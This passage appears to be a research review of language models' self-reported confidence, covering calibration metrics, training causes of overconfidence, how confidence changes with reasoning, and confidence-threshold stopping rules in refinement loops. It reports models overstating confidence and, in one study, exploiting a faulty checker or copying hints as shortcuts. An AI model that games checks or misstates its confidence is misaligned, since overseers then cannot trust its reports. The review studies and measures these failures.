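This finding shows when a rating forms, but not why ratings are high. Gemma was only moderately overconfident in this experiment, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. In a reasoning loop, a request for confidence right after an answer probably retrieves an evaluation the model has already made and does not necessarily start a new check. The main experiments used prompts that requested only a rating, so a prompt that makes the model re-examine its answer first could have a different effect.

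Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that raise a model's reported confidence. Two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each answered factual questions and then reported a confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one in the assistant's turn and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They kept the cases where that preference dropped sharply and traced which parts of the network accounted for the difference.

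Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components reproduced most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were largely the same across three question sets, which suggests that a fairly fixed part of the network raises the confidence number whatever the topic.

The choice of cases weakens this interpretation. A model that gave a wrong answer presumably rated it as more plausible than the correct one, so its confidence could fall when the researchers substituted the correct answer, even if no part of the network generally inflated confidence. The researchers also ran the search on errors where the correct answer raised confidence, and none of the ten most important components matched. Their other substitution tests suggest that the original circuit responds to the answer the model committed to, largely regardless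 of whether it is correct, which is close to the ownership effect.

### Testing the calibration gain

Zhao and colleagues then interfered with the ten most important components while the models reported their confidence. The most striking result was for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, where replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

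They also report that the Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.161. This score is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and either poor calibration or poor discrimination raises it.

Like the earlier model that said 70% every time, a model that always reports its average accuracy has an ECE of zero. At 20% accuracy, its Brier score would also be close to Llama's:

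0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

Llama's scores are consistent with an accuracy of about 20%, so the intervention may have done little more than replace confidence reports averaging around 77% with reports around 20%.

A second check does not require knowing the accuracy. If the original ECE of 0.570 means that the reports were too high by 0.57 on average, subtracting 0.57 from every report would reduce the Brier score by 0.57², or 0.325, from 0.495 to 0.170. The actual intervention reached 0.161, so nearly all of the gain could come from lowering the average. On MMLU, the same subtraction would have given Llama a score of about 0.236, slightly better than the 0.242 the researchers achieved.

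Some settings did better than this. Steering at half strength gave Llama a Brier score of 0.146 on PopQA, lower than any constant report could score at 20% accuracy, so its reports must have differed somewhat between right and wrong answers. Qwen's score on PopQA fell to 0.130, well below the 0.188 that subtraction would give. Either better ranking or less scatter in the reports could explain that. Zhao and colleagues give no AUROC from before or after the interventions, so there is no direct evidence that ranking improved.

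A low ECE is also easy to get without touching the network. On the same questions, Platt scaling, which fits a curve from reported confidence to observed accuracy, brought Llama's ECE down to 0.008. It normally leaves the order of the answers unchanged. (Zhao and colleagues say they did not set out to beat such methods, and offer the improvement as further evidence that they had found the right components.)

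Some evidence suggests that interventions like this change the level of confidence without improving its ranking. Kumaran found that the hidden-state directions for commitment and correctness in Gemma 4 were almost exactly at right angles. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Miao and Ungar (2026) found the same relationship between calibration and stated confidence. If stated confidence is that separate from the evidence about correctness, lowering it does not by itself connect it to that evidence.

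### What training rewards

The older explanation for why models give high confidence numbers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the language model can learn to sound confident without being right more often.

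*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives early evidence from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, used more phrases that weaken a claim than phrases that strengthen it, while models trained with RLHF did the reverse. The study looked for the origin of this overconfidence in reward models and the human ratings used to train them. It examined wording, not numerical confidence.

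Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, extended the argument to numerical confidence scores. They compared two pairs of models, each with one version from before preference training and one from after, and asked every model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a wider range of the scale, while the later ones mostly gave high scores.

They then tested reward models directly by attaching a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, even when people had rejected the response. A language model could therefore increase its reward just by raising its stated confidence.

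To test whether this bias affected the language model, Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Llama3-8B trained with this reward model had an ECE on GSM8K 6.4 points lower than after ordinary training, and slightly higher accuracy. Using the same confidence prompts with the original reward model worked less well, so the improvement did not come only from practice at giving numbers; the new scoring also helped. The experiment shows that reward-model bias can inflate confidence, but not how much it contributes to the confidence of today's models, which are much larger and trained differently.

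Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared more recent models before and after the whole of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Across the six open models in their ownership study, the ECE of the percentage reports averaged 0.39 for the base versions and 0.55 for the post-trained versions prompted in the same plain format. Prompting the post-trained versions in their chat format raised the average to 0.61.

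Post-training therefore added more error than the chat format did. But the base models were already badly calibrated when they had to state a percentage, so post-training can't be the only source. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show which part added the error.

### Rewards for correctness alone

Current reasoning models also learn from automatic checks, such as whether a math answer matches the known solution. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c, the expected reward is:

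p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The stated confidence c does not appear in the result, so reports of 10% and 100% earn the same reward. This training therefore does not directly correct a false report. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that such rewards don't penalize guessing either. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

This explains why overconfidence can survive training, but not why confidence would rise. Under the formula, a model gains nothing by reporting 100% rather than 10%. Yet in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on correctness alone raised its average confidence on competition math problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence scores also became more alike, with their variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001. The rise must be a side effect of learning to solve problems. Training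 may make the model settle more firmly on a single line of reasoning, whether or not it is right. The result comes from one fairly small model, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in other models.

The best evidence that the reward matters comes from experiments that change it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* added a penalty for inaccurate confidence and found that calibration improved, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes reward schemes, some of which favor overconfidence and some underconfidence. Language models therefore don't inevitably report high confidence. Recent Claude models reported low confidence on the author-naming task, which is consistent with this but doesn't show how their developers trained them.

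Saturation may be harder to train away than overconfidence. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), methods that reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately usually have it write that confidence as an ordinary number, and those numbers still cluster on a few values.

### Claims with no rival answer

Nearly all of these experiments used finished answers, and many used multiple-choice questions, where the model can see the alternatives. An intermediate claim in a reasoning loop usually comes without alternatives. For example, the model writes that a function is increasing or that a contract was signed in March, and then rates only that statement.

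The ownership effect probably carries over to intermediate claims, because they normally sit in the model's own turn and the effect does not depend on visible alternatives. On MMLU, the average gap in the percentage reports was 18 points with the options listed and 16.5 without them. The models' ratings of the four options also added up to as much as 315%, which suggests that the models did not lower their rating of one answer to account for the others, even when all four were listed. With a single claim, a controller has no such total to check and can't detect the excess.

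The commitment explanation is plausible here too, but nobody has tested it. Kumaran's reasoning models showed the effect on questions they answered in their own words, so it isn't limited to multiple choice. A model that uses a claim in its next step has in effect committed to it, and a high rating may reflect only that commitment. The comparison with token probabilities is harder to apply here. For the first four models, Kumaran used the probabilities of a few option letters, but a free-form claim has no such list of options, and its wording can vary without changing its meaning.

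The evidence from inside the network is the least certain to apply to long reasoning. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found the stored evaluation at the line break after a short answer, and a claim in the middle of a long argument may have no equivalent point. When they tested a reasoning model, Magistral Small, they found that information about confidence was also spread across the written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found their circuit in small models giving short factual answers and did not look for it in longer reasoning.

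The training explanation applies at least as strongly to intermediate claims as to final answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can make a false intermediate claim and still earn full reward, either by correcting the error later or by reaching the right answer by luck. Its stated confidence in that claim doesn't affect the reward.

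## What happens to confidence as reasoning continues

A confidence threshold helps a loop only if further reasoning raises the model's reported confidence when its answer is right and lowers it, or at least doesn't raise it, when the answer is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Some have found that confidence rises with little or no gain in accuracy, while others have found that self-reports become informative only after the model has reasoned at some length. The findings differ partly because the researchers used different measures and partly because the models did different things with the extra reasoning.

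### Rising confidence in a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy motions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100. A larger total shows overconfidence, even if no one judges the debate.

In one version, each model faced a copy of itself, and the prompt said that the opponent was equally capable. The average estimate rose from 64.1% after the opening speech to 75.2% after the last, so the two sides' final estimates added up to about 150%. In another version, the prompt also gave the odds of winning as exactly 50%, and the average estimate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

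The second result is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the rise came between the first and second speeches, and the last 1.3 points were not statistically significant. Some models also began well below 50 (Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36), so part of the rise may be very low estimates moving back towards the middle.

The timing of the question also encouraged high estimates, because each model answered just after writing its newest speech and before seeing the opponent's. A careful debater would still allow for the missing reply. A model in a reflection loop is in a similar position when it rates a draft it has just revised. But policy debates have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether confidence rises faster than accuracy.

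### Deeper reasoning on questions with answers

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence changes with the level of reasoning, using questions with known answers. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels and averaged the two models' results. They conclude that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply, but the results differ by benchmark.

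On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. On StrategyQA, where the models were already fairly accurate, neither changed much. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

Even the GPQA result probably involves rising confidence. If a model is overconfident all along the scale, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so:

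change in confidence = change in ECE + change in accuracy = −5.5 + 10.8 = +5.3 points

By this estimate, confidence rose by about five points and calibration improved only because accuracy rose more. This explanation also fits SimpleQA, where accuracy barely rose. An improvement in ECE with deeper reasoning may therefore not be evidence that the model has become better at judging its answers.

### The lock-in model

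Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose "hypothesis lock-in" to explain why confidence might exceed accuracy. In this theory, the model settles on a hypothesis in the opening words of its reasoning. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the text tends to support that hypothesis. The model then bases its confidence on how consistent the text is, and a longer text contains more apparent support.

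Suppose the first hypothesis is wrong with probability ε. Under lock-in, accuracy stays at 1 − ε however long the reasoning runs, while confidence c(B) grows with the reasoning budget B. The gap between them is:

c(B) − (1 − ε)

Hiremath and Hiremath predict that expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, will follow a U shape as reasoning continues. They expect a little reasoning to lower the error by correcting surface mistakes, and further reasoning to raise it as lock-in takes over.

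They tested the theory on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-meter wall if it slips back each night. Only Llama-3.1-8B has results for all four amounts of reasoning. Average confidence in this table is the reported accuracy plus the reported overconfidence gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.044 |
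| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The reported ECE rises and then falls, which is closer to an upside-down U. These figures also can't be right. Overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another, so ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. With no reasoning, that gap is 49 points, so ECE must be at least 0.49, but the reported value is 0.044.

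The other two columns do not support lock-in either. Confidence started near its maximum and rose by three points, while accuracy, which would stay fixed under lock-in, rose by 28. Only 42% of the responses in the whole study were usable, and excluding replies that hedged without giving a number may have inflated the average confidence. Lock-in could still explain particular errors. For example, a model gave one wrong answer to a logic question with a confidence of 1.0 both without reasoning and after a few sentences of it.

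Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a stopping rule, which they did not test. It ends the reasoning when reported confidence exceeds a separate estimate of accuracy by a set margin. A loop that followed this rule would return its answer at the point where the model seemed overconfident in it.

### Reasoning that brings up alternatives

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They gave 270 questions, roughly half factual and half mathematical, to a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and set a budget for how long it reasoned. The model had to answer at once when the budget was zero, and under larger budgets the software added "Wait," whenever it finished early, which made it continue.

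As reasoning increased from 100 to 500 tokens, the AUROC of the self-reports rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% on right answers but fell to about 80% on wrong ones.

The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly improved the answers. Accuracy was 51% for immediate answers and 53% with about 200 tokens of reasoning, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, so better answers can't explain much of the rise in AUROC.

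Podolak and Verma think the confidence a model reports mostly reflects the alternatives that came up in its reasoning. For example, if a model is asked where Charles Babbage was born and considers both Cambridge and London, it has a reason for doubt that it would lack if it had just written "Cambridge". They found that a second model could recover similar confidence values from the written reasoning alone, which supports this view.

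They also infer that the model has no internal confidence estimate to report until it has explored. This inference is too strong, because Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found a stored evaluation in Gemma 3 immediately after a short answer. Answering immediately is also unusual for a model trained to reason first, so its starting AUROC of 0.56 may be lower than an ordinary chat model's.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models problems with many solutions, such as to find every timetable without a clash or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. They compared each model's confidence with the share of valid solutions it had found. With short reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.78 in all three model families. Long reasoning lowered it by at least 0.18, to below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the open models stayed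 above 0.56.

Most of these comparisons, such as GPT-4o mini against o4-mini or DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1, changed the model as well as the length of its reasoning. Only Qwen3-8B was the same model in both modes. In one test with long reasoning, it found only 10% of the valid timetables, and its ECE was still 0.77.

Longer reasoning was also associated with lower confidence, but harder problems could cause both. A better test was to interrupt the reasoning at several points and ask for an answer. With more rounds of reflection, the models found more solutions and became less confident. This task gives the models a reason to lower their confidence, because each new solution is evidence that the earlier list was incomplete. More reasoning about a question with one answer may not produce such evidence.

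### Length or doubt

Some of these findings are compatible. ECE can get worse while AUROC improves if confidence rises on all answers but rises more on correct ones. The studies also cover different amounts of reasoning, since Podolak and Verma started with none, while even the lowest setting in Mei and colleagues' experiment included some.

Confidence in wrong answers, however, rose in one study and fell in the other. Apart from the choice of models, the most likely reason for the difference is the word "Wait,", which prompts a model to reconsider as well as to continue. A model that extends its reasoning by itself may just elaborate on its first idea.

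A second experiment by Mei and colleagues supports this. In a new session, the model read the earlier reasoning and gave a new confidence in the same answer. A neutral prompt made average ECE slightly worse, while prompts that asked for flaws made it better, especially on SimpleQA. But calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a builder can't assume that a critical prompt will improve it.

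### When the answer is fixed early

A model that has already settled on an answer can write pages of reasoning without reconsidering it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They cut a finished chain of reasoning at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point, they had the model answer immediately several times and counted how many answers matched its final one.

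In one of their examples, agreement climbs from 12% at the start to 99% at the end, so the reasoning evidently led to the answer. In another, agreement is at least 92% from the beginning. They classified the chains by the rank correlation between position and agreement, and counted anything below 0.4 as early commitment. They then used o3-mini to check automatically for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported claims.

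| Benchmark | Flaws per chain, early commitment | Flaws per chain, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on CSQA and very small on MuSR. The pattern held on the other three benchmarks when the researchers moved the dividing line anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, but they do not list MuSR. Worse reasoning behind wrong answers doesn't fully explain the difference, because it also appears among correct CSQA answers. With the line at 0.5, 12.5% of the early-commitment chains that reached correct answers had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the gradual ones.

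There are two reasons to treat the counts as rough. The correlation measures whether agreement rises, not where it starts, so a chain that wandered between answers could also count as early commitment. The checker may also be unreliable. The most common flaw it found was a final answer that contradicts the reasoning, but the example Gai and colleagues give of this flaw is consistent. The question asked which idea a man named James might not like. The reasoning was that James would probably like the "control model", and the final answer was "manual".

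### Training against early commitment

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make early commitment worse. On hard problems, a model seldom produces reasoning that builds gradually to a right answer, so training has little of it to reward. Using a larger model may not help, since the largest of three untuned Qwen3 models committed early most often.

Gai and colleagues therefore changed the reward. During training they cut each chain at six points, and let a₁ to a₆ be the share of immediate answers that were correct at each one. (Agreement here is with the correct answer, not with the model's own final answer.) They then subtracted this penalty:

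η × (0.5a₁ + 0.3a₂ + 0.1a₃ − 0.1a₄ − 0.3a₅ − 0.5a₆)

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. A chain whose immediate answers are all correct gets a penalty of zero. If the share of correct immediate answers rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the sum is −0.7, so subtracting it gives the chain a bonus.

The largest gain was on a hard version of Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1%, and the share of chains with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Accuracy rose less on other tasks, from 79.2% to 81.4% on an easier version of the game, by 3 to 6 points on science questions, and from 32.2% to 35.1% on hard math problems.

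Part of the Countdown gain came because the formula, besides discouraging early commitment, gives credit to chains that pass through the right answer and then end on a wrong one. When the researchers applied the formula only to chains that ended correctly, the gain was 24 points instead of 42.

### What carries over to self-reports

The findings above concern agreement between immediate answers, and a model's self-reported confidence need not follow that agreement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, compared the two over the course of the same reasoning. They created situations in which a model could reach an answer by a shortcut, such as copying a hint attributed to a Stanford professor or exploiting a faulty checker, and tested whether high confidence early in the reasoning would expose the shortcut.

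Agreement among eight sampled answers detected when the model had taken a shortcut with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.94 across six settings. The AUROC for self-reported confidence ranged from 0.33 to 0.76. It was below 0.5 in three settings, where the model tended to report less confidence when it had taken a shortcut.

This fits poorly with Kumaran's finding that self-reported confidence follows a model's readiness to commit, which would predict high numbers on these answers. The shortcut experiment doesn't resolve the conflict, because it used a small model and measured confidence that the answer would pass a checker. It does show that a controller can't rely on the reported number to detect answers that were fixed early.

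The warning about later work does carry over. If the answer is already fixed, another pass may add text and apparent support without testing anything. Rules that force extra iterations have the same problem.

### Early values and late ones

In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence through long chains of reasoning. Each time the model wrote "Wait", they had it give an answer and averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Confidence tended to rise whether the final answer was right or wrong. Confidence at early steps distinguished right runs from wrong ones better than confidence at late steps, when the two groups' values overlapped.

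Some of that overlap may arise because many of the easy successes had ended by the late steps, leaving the wrong runs to be compared with the more difficult correct ones. On competition math, Qwen3-4B's correct runs averaged about 12,000 tokens and its wrong runs more than 25,000. A controller has to work with the same mix of runs, so late confidence is less useful to it whatever causes the overlap.

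The researchers built a stopping method on this, called CoDE-Stop, which ends the reasoning under either of two conditions. One is a confidence threshold that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two steps and then stays there. The other is a score for unstable reasoning. With cᵢ as the confidence at step i, the method flags the step if:

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

The left side is the current confidence plus its latest change. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the left side is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, and the step is flagged. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 0.70, which is not flagged. The score adds up the flags, with more weight on early steps, and the run ends when the total reaches a limit.

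Hosseini and colleagues report using 25% to 50% fewer reasoning tokens, averaged over four benchmarks. The reductions in this table are somewhat smaller because they are based on total tokens, including those used for the intermediate answers.

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, CoDE-Stop | Total tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 76.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 78.1% | 43% |
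| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 22% |
| Nemotron 8B | 73.2% | 71.3% | 19% |

The method saved the most tokens on Qwen3-14B and also reduced its accuracy the most. The model's GPQA score fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. An earlier method that used only a fixed confidence threshold scored 56.0% on the same questions, so the threshold probably caused most of the loss.

The instability score is instead used to stop runs that are making no progress, which saves tokens but doesn't correct their answers. It also can't catch a run that is steadily confident and wrong, because such a run raises no flags. It would be of little use with saturated self-reports, because a model that reports 95 at every step never triggers it.

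### The effect of surrounding text

The amount of reasoning also depends on what else is in the model's context. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems alone and with unrelated material, such as long passages of Shakespeare or an earlier exchange about another problem. The models usually reasoned less when the unrelated material was present, by up to 74%.

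Shorter reasoning sometimes did little harm. Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA after an earlier, unrelated problem, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. But with Shakespeare in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

Most of the lost reasoning was checking done after the model reached a first answer. With Shakespeare in its prompt, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner, but its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. The researchers then took nearly finished chains, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of added text. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the added text. The reasoning before the cut was identical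 in both cases, so the added text caused the difference.

The effect matters for loops that keep old drafts and criticisms in the prompt, as *Self-Refine* does, because the prompt grows with every iteration. Later iterations could do less checking partly because the prompt is longer. If Podolak and Verma are right that useful doubts come up during reasoning, the confidence reports from those iterations could also become less informative. But old drafts are relevant to the question, so they may not have the same effect as unrelated text from Shakespeare.

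## When a confidence threshold stops a loop too early

High confidence in a wrong answer does harm only if it leads the controller to stop the loop when more work would have corrected the answer. Whether a stop is premature therefore depends on both the answer the loop returned and the answer it would have returned had it run to its limit T.

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, define the gain from continuing a chain of reasoning. Their formula works equally well for a loop, with right answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0:

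gain at iteration t = (final answer) − (answer at t)

| Answer at the stop | Answer after running to T | Gain from continuing | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 | Premature stop |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Saves work on a question the loop would have failed |
| Right | Right | 0 | Saves work |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | Keeps a right answer the loop would have lost |

A count of wrong answers at the stop combines the first two rows. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 44% of answers were wrong when token-probability confidence first passed 0.95, averaged over 25 pairs of model and benchmark. That is a bad result for a 0.95 threshold, but it includes questions the model would also have got wrong with full reasoning. Wang and colleagues likewise penalize a confident stop whenever the current answer is wrong, regardless of whether more reasoning would have corrected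 it. Only their penalty for abandoning a question as hopeless depends on later answers, through the share of remaining steps at which the answer would have been right.

The comparison is also partly random, because a model that samples its output can continue from the same point twice and end with different answers. It is therefore best to average the gain over several continuations. Some runs also keep switching between right and wrong answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, call a run noisy if it switches at least ten times. For such a run, whether a stop was premature depends largely on where the limit T falls.

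A right answer reached by luck counts as a success in the table. Nguyen and colleagues used another model to score, on a scale from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning before the stop supported the answer. On TruthfulQA, right answers from most of the early-stopping methods scored 10 to 32 points lower than those from full reasoning. Those stops were not premature, since the answers were right, but weak support matters if a later step or a reader relies on the reasoning. The same reasoning could also easily fail on a similar question.

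### When every first report passes

If every first report is at least τ, the loop always stops after one iteration. It returns the same answers as a single call, but with the extra step of asking for a rating. It stops too early whenever the first answer is wrong and further iterations would have corrected it. Changing τ makes no difference as long as τ stays at or below the lowest first report.

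Raising τ past the value where reported confidence clusters makes the loop keep working on many answers that are already right. In Dai and Wang's test of GPT-5.2, moving τ from 0.95 to 0.96 would send another 42.1% of the answers back for more work, with nearly six right answers for every wrong one.

Saturated confidence can still be harmless. On Sánchez's chart questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's first answer was right 97.1% of the time, so a loop that always accepted it could stop too early at most 2.9% of the time.

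### Lucky high reports

If the model's first reported confidence is below the threshold, the loop continues and the model reports again. Each new report gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the threshold by luck, and the controller stops the loop as soon as an answer passes. Scientists who collect data until a result looks convincing have the same problem, which statisticians call optional stopping.

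Suppose a model keeps the same answer throughout a loop, and that answer is right 70% of the time. At each iteration, the model reports a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5, equally often. Each report is perfectly calibrated on its own, so the answer is right 90% of the time when the report is 0.9 and 50% when it is 0.5. The reports are independent given whether the answer is right.

A right answer is more likely than a wrong one to receive a 0.9:

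P(0.9 | right) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 0.643

P(0.9 | wrong) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.167

Now let the loop stop at the first 0.9, with at most five iterations. The chance of at least one 0.9 in five reports is 1 − 0.357⁵ = 0.994 for a right answer and 1 − 0.833⁵ = 0.598 for a wrong one. Among the loops that stop on a 0.9, the share with a right answer is:

(0.7 × 0.994) / (0.7 × 0.994 + 0.3 × 0.598) = 0.795

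The accepted answers are right 79.5% of the time, although every one of them has a report of 0.9. The shortfall comes from the later stops:

| Iteration of the first 0.9 | Share of all loops | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 62.3% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| None in five | 12.5% | 3.3% |

When a model reports 0.9 confidence after four reports of 0.5, its answer is usually wrong. Raising the iteration limit lowers the accuracy of accepted answers, from 73.6% at Confluent's default limit of ten iterations to 70% with no limit, because every answer eventually receives a 0.9.

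None of these stops is premature, because the answer never changes. However, answers accepted at 0.9 are no longer right 90% of the time. A stop can be premature when later iterations could correct the answer. Suppose a draft would be wrong for three iterations and right from the fourth onwards. If the model reports confidence as before, the draft has a 42% chance of receiving a 0.9 in those three iterations, and the loop would then return the wrong answer.

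The effect depends on fresh randomness in each report. If the model repeated its first report every time, extra iterations would add no chances to pass the threshold, and the accepted answers would stay 90% right. Real loops probably fall between these two cases. When reports are saturated, the loop stops before this kind of luck can matter, so a builder who removes saturation may start to see the effect.

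### Confidence in one claim, read as confidence in the answer

A model may be 95% confident in its latest claim, and rightly so, while the answer depends on ten such claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

For a 95% chance that all ten are true, each would need a confidence of about 99.5%.

Multiplying the ratings can be correct even when the steps are not independent. When a model rates a step in an argument, it often assumes the earlier steps are right. If 95% is the chance that each step is right given that the earlier ones are, multiplying gives the exact chance that all ten are right. If the numbers are separate ratings of related claims, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50%, when no two claims are ever false together, to 95%, when they are always false together.

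Averaging the confidences, as Şenol's Chain-of-Self-Questioning does, can hide one doubtful claim. Ten claims at 95% average 95%, but so do nine at 100% and one at 50%, in which case the chance that every required claim is true is at most 50%.

The accuracy of the final answer may differ from the 60%, because the answer may not need every claim and can be right even if one is false. But an answer that requires every claim to be true can't be more probable than the least probable claim. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test models for violations of rules like this by asking for the probabilities of related events, either in one conversation or in separate ones. If a loop rates each claim in a separate call, nothing keeps the ratings consistent with one another or with the rating of the whole answer.

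### The condition for a safe threshold

A threshold is safe if the reports are calibrated given everything seen so far:

P(answer at t is right | everything seen up to iteration t) = c_t

Here c_t must refer to the whole answer, and "everything seen" includes the number of iterations and the earlier reports, drafts and criticisms. Every loop that stops on the threshold has such a history and a final report of at least τ. If at least a share τ of the answers is right for each history, then at least that share is right across all these loops, whatever rule the controller uses to stop.

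Calibration at each iteration separately is a weaker condition, because it also counts loops that would already have stopped. In the worked example, an answer given with 0.9 confidence at iteration five is right 90% of the time across all the loops that could have run that far. But the only loops still running have already reported 0.5 four times, and their 0.9 answers are right only 23.3% of the time. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) makes the same distinction for statistical tests, where a guarantee that holds at fixed times is not enough for someone who may stop at any time.

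Calibration among the loops that reach each iteration without stopping is enough for a controller with one fixed τ. A builder can check this on questions with known answers by grouping the stops by iteration, as in the table above.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves a matching result for choosing between two hypotheses. Odds computed from all the data so far stay calibrated under any stopping rule. The proof for the simplest case, with even starting odds, groups together all the data sequences that end with odds of c to 1. Each sequence is c times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the group as a whole is too.

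The reports in the example contain enough information to do this. The odds that the answer is right start at 7 to 3. Each report of 0.9 multiplies them by 0.643/0.167 = 3.86, and each 0.5 multiplies them by 0.357/0.833 = 0.43. A 0.5 followed by a 0.9 gives odds of 3.86 to 1, or 79.4%, so the loop should continue. A controller that stopped only when the odds reached 9 to 1 would stop 66% of the loops within five iterations, and 91% of those answers would be right. The simple threshold stops 87.5% of the loops in that time, but only 79.5% of those answers are right.

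This calculation needs the right starting odds and multipliers, which a builder must measure on similar questions. Hendriksen and colleagues warn that calibration has limited practical value when the starting probabilities are convenient defaults that nobody fully believes. The reports must also be as independent as the calculation assumes. If a model mostly repeats itself, counting each repetition as new evidence produces overconfidence again.

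In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) accumulate evidence in a similar way within one chain of reasoning. After each step, they measure how widely the model's token probabilities are spread in a trial answer. They turn this into a score for whether the model has settled on an answer, add it to a running total and reset the total to zero if it goes negative. Reasoning stops when the total reaches the threshold h. In theory, a model that never settles will run for at least eʰ steps on average before the rule stops it, or about 20 steps when h is 3. The guarantee covers only whether the model has settled, and a model can settle on a wrong answer. In their data, accuracy was below 20% before the model settled and only somewhat above 60% afterwards.

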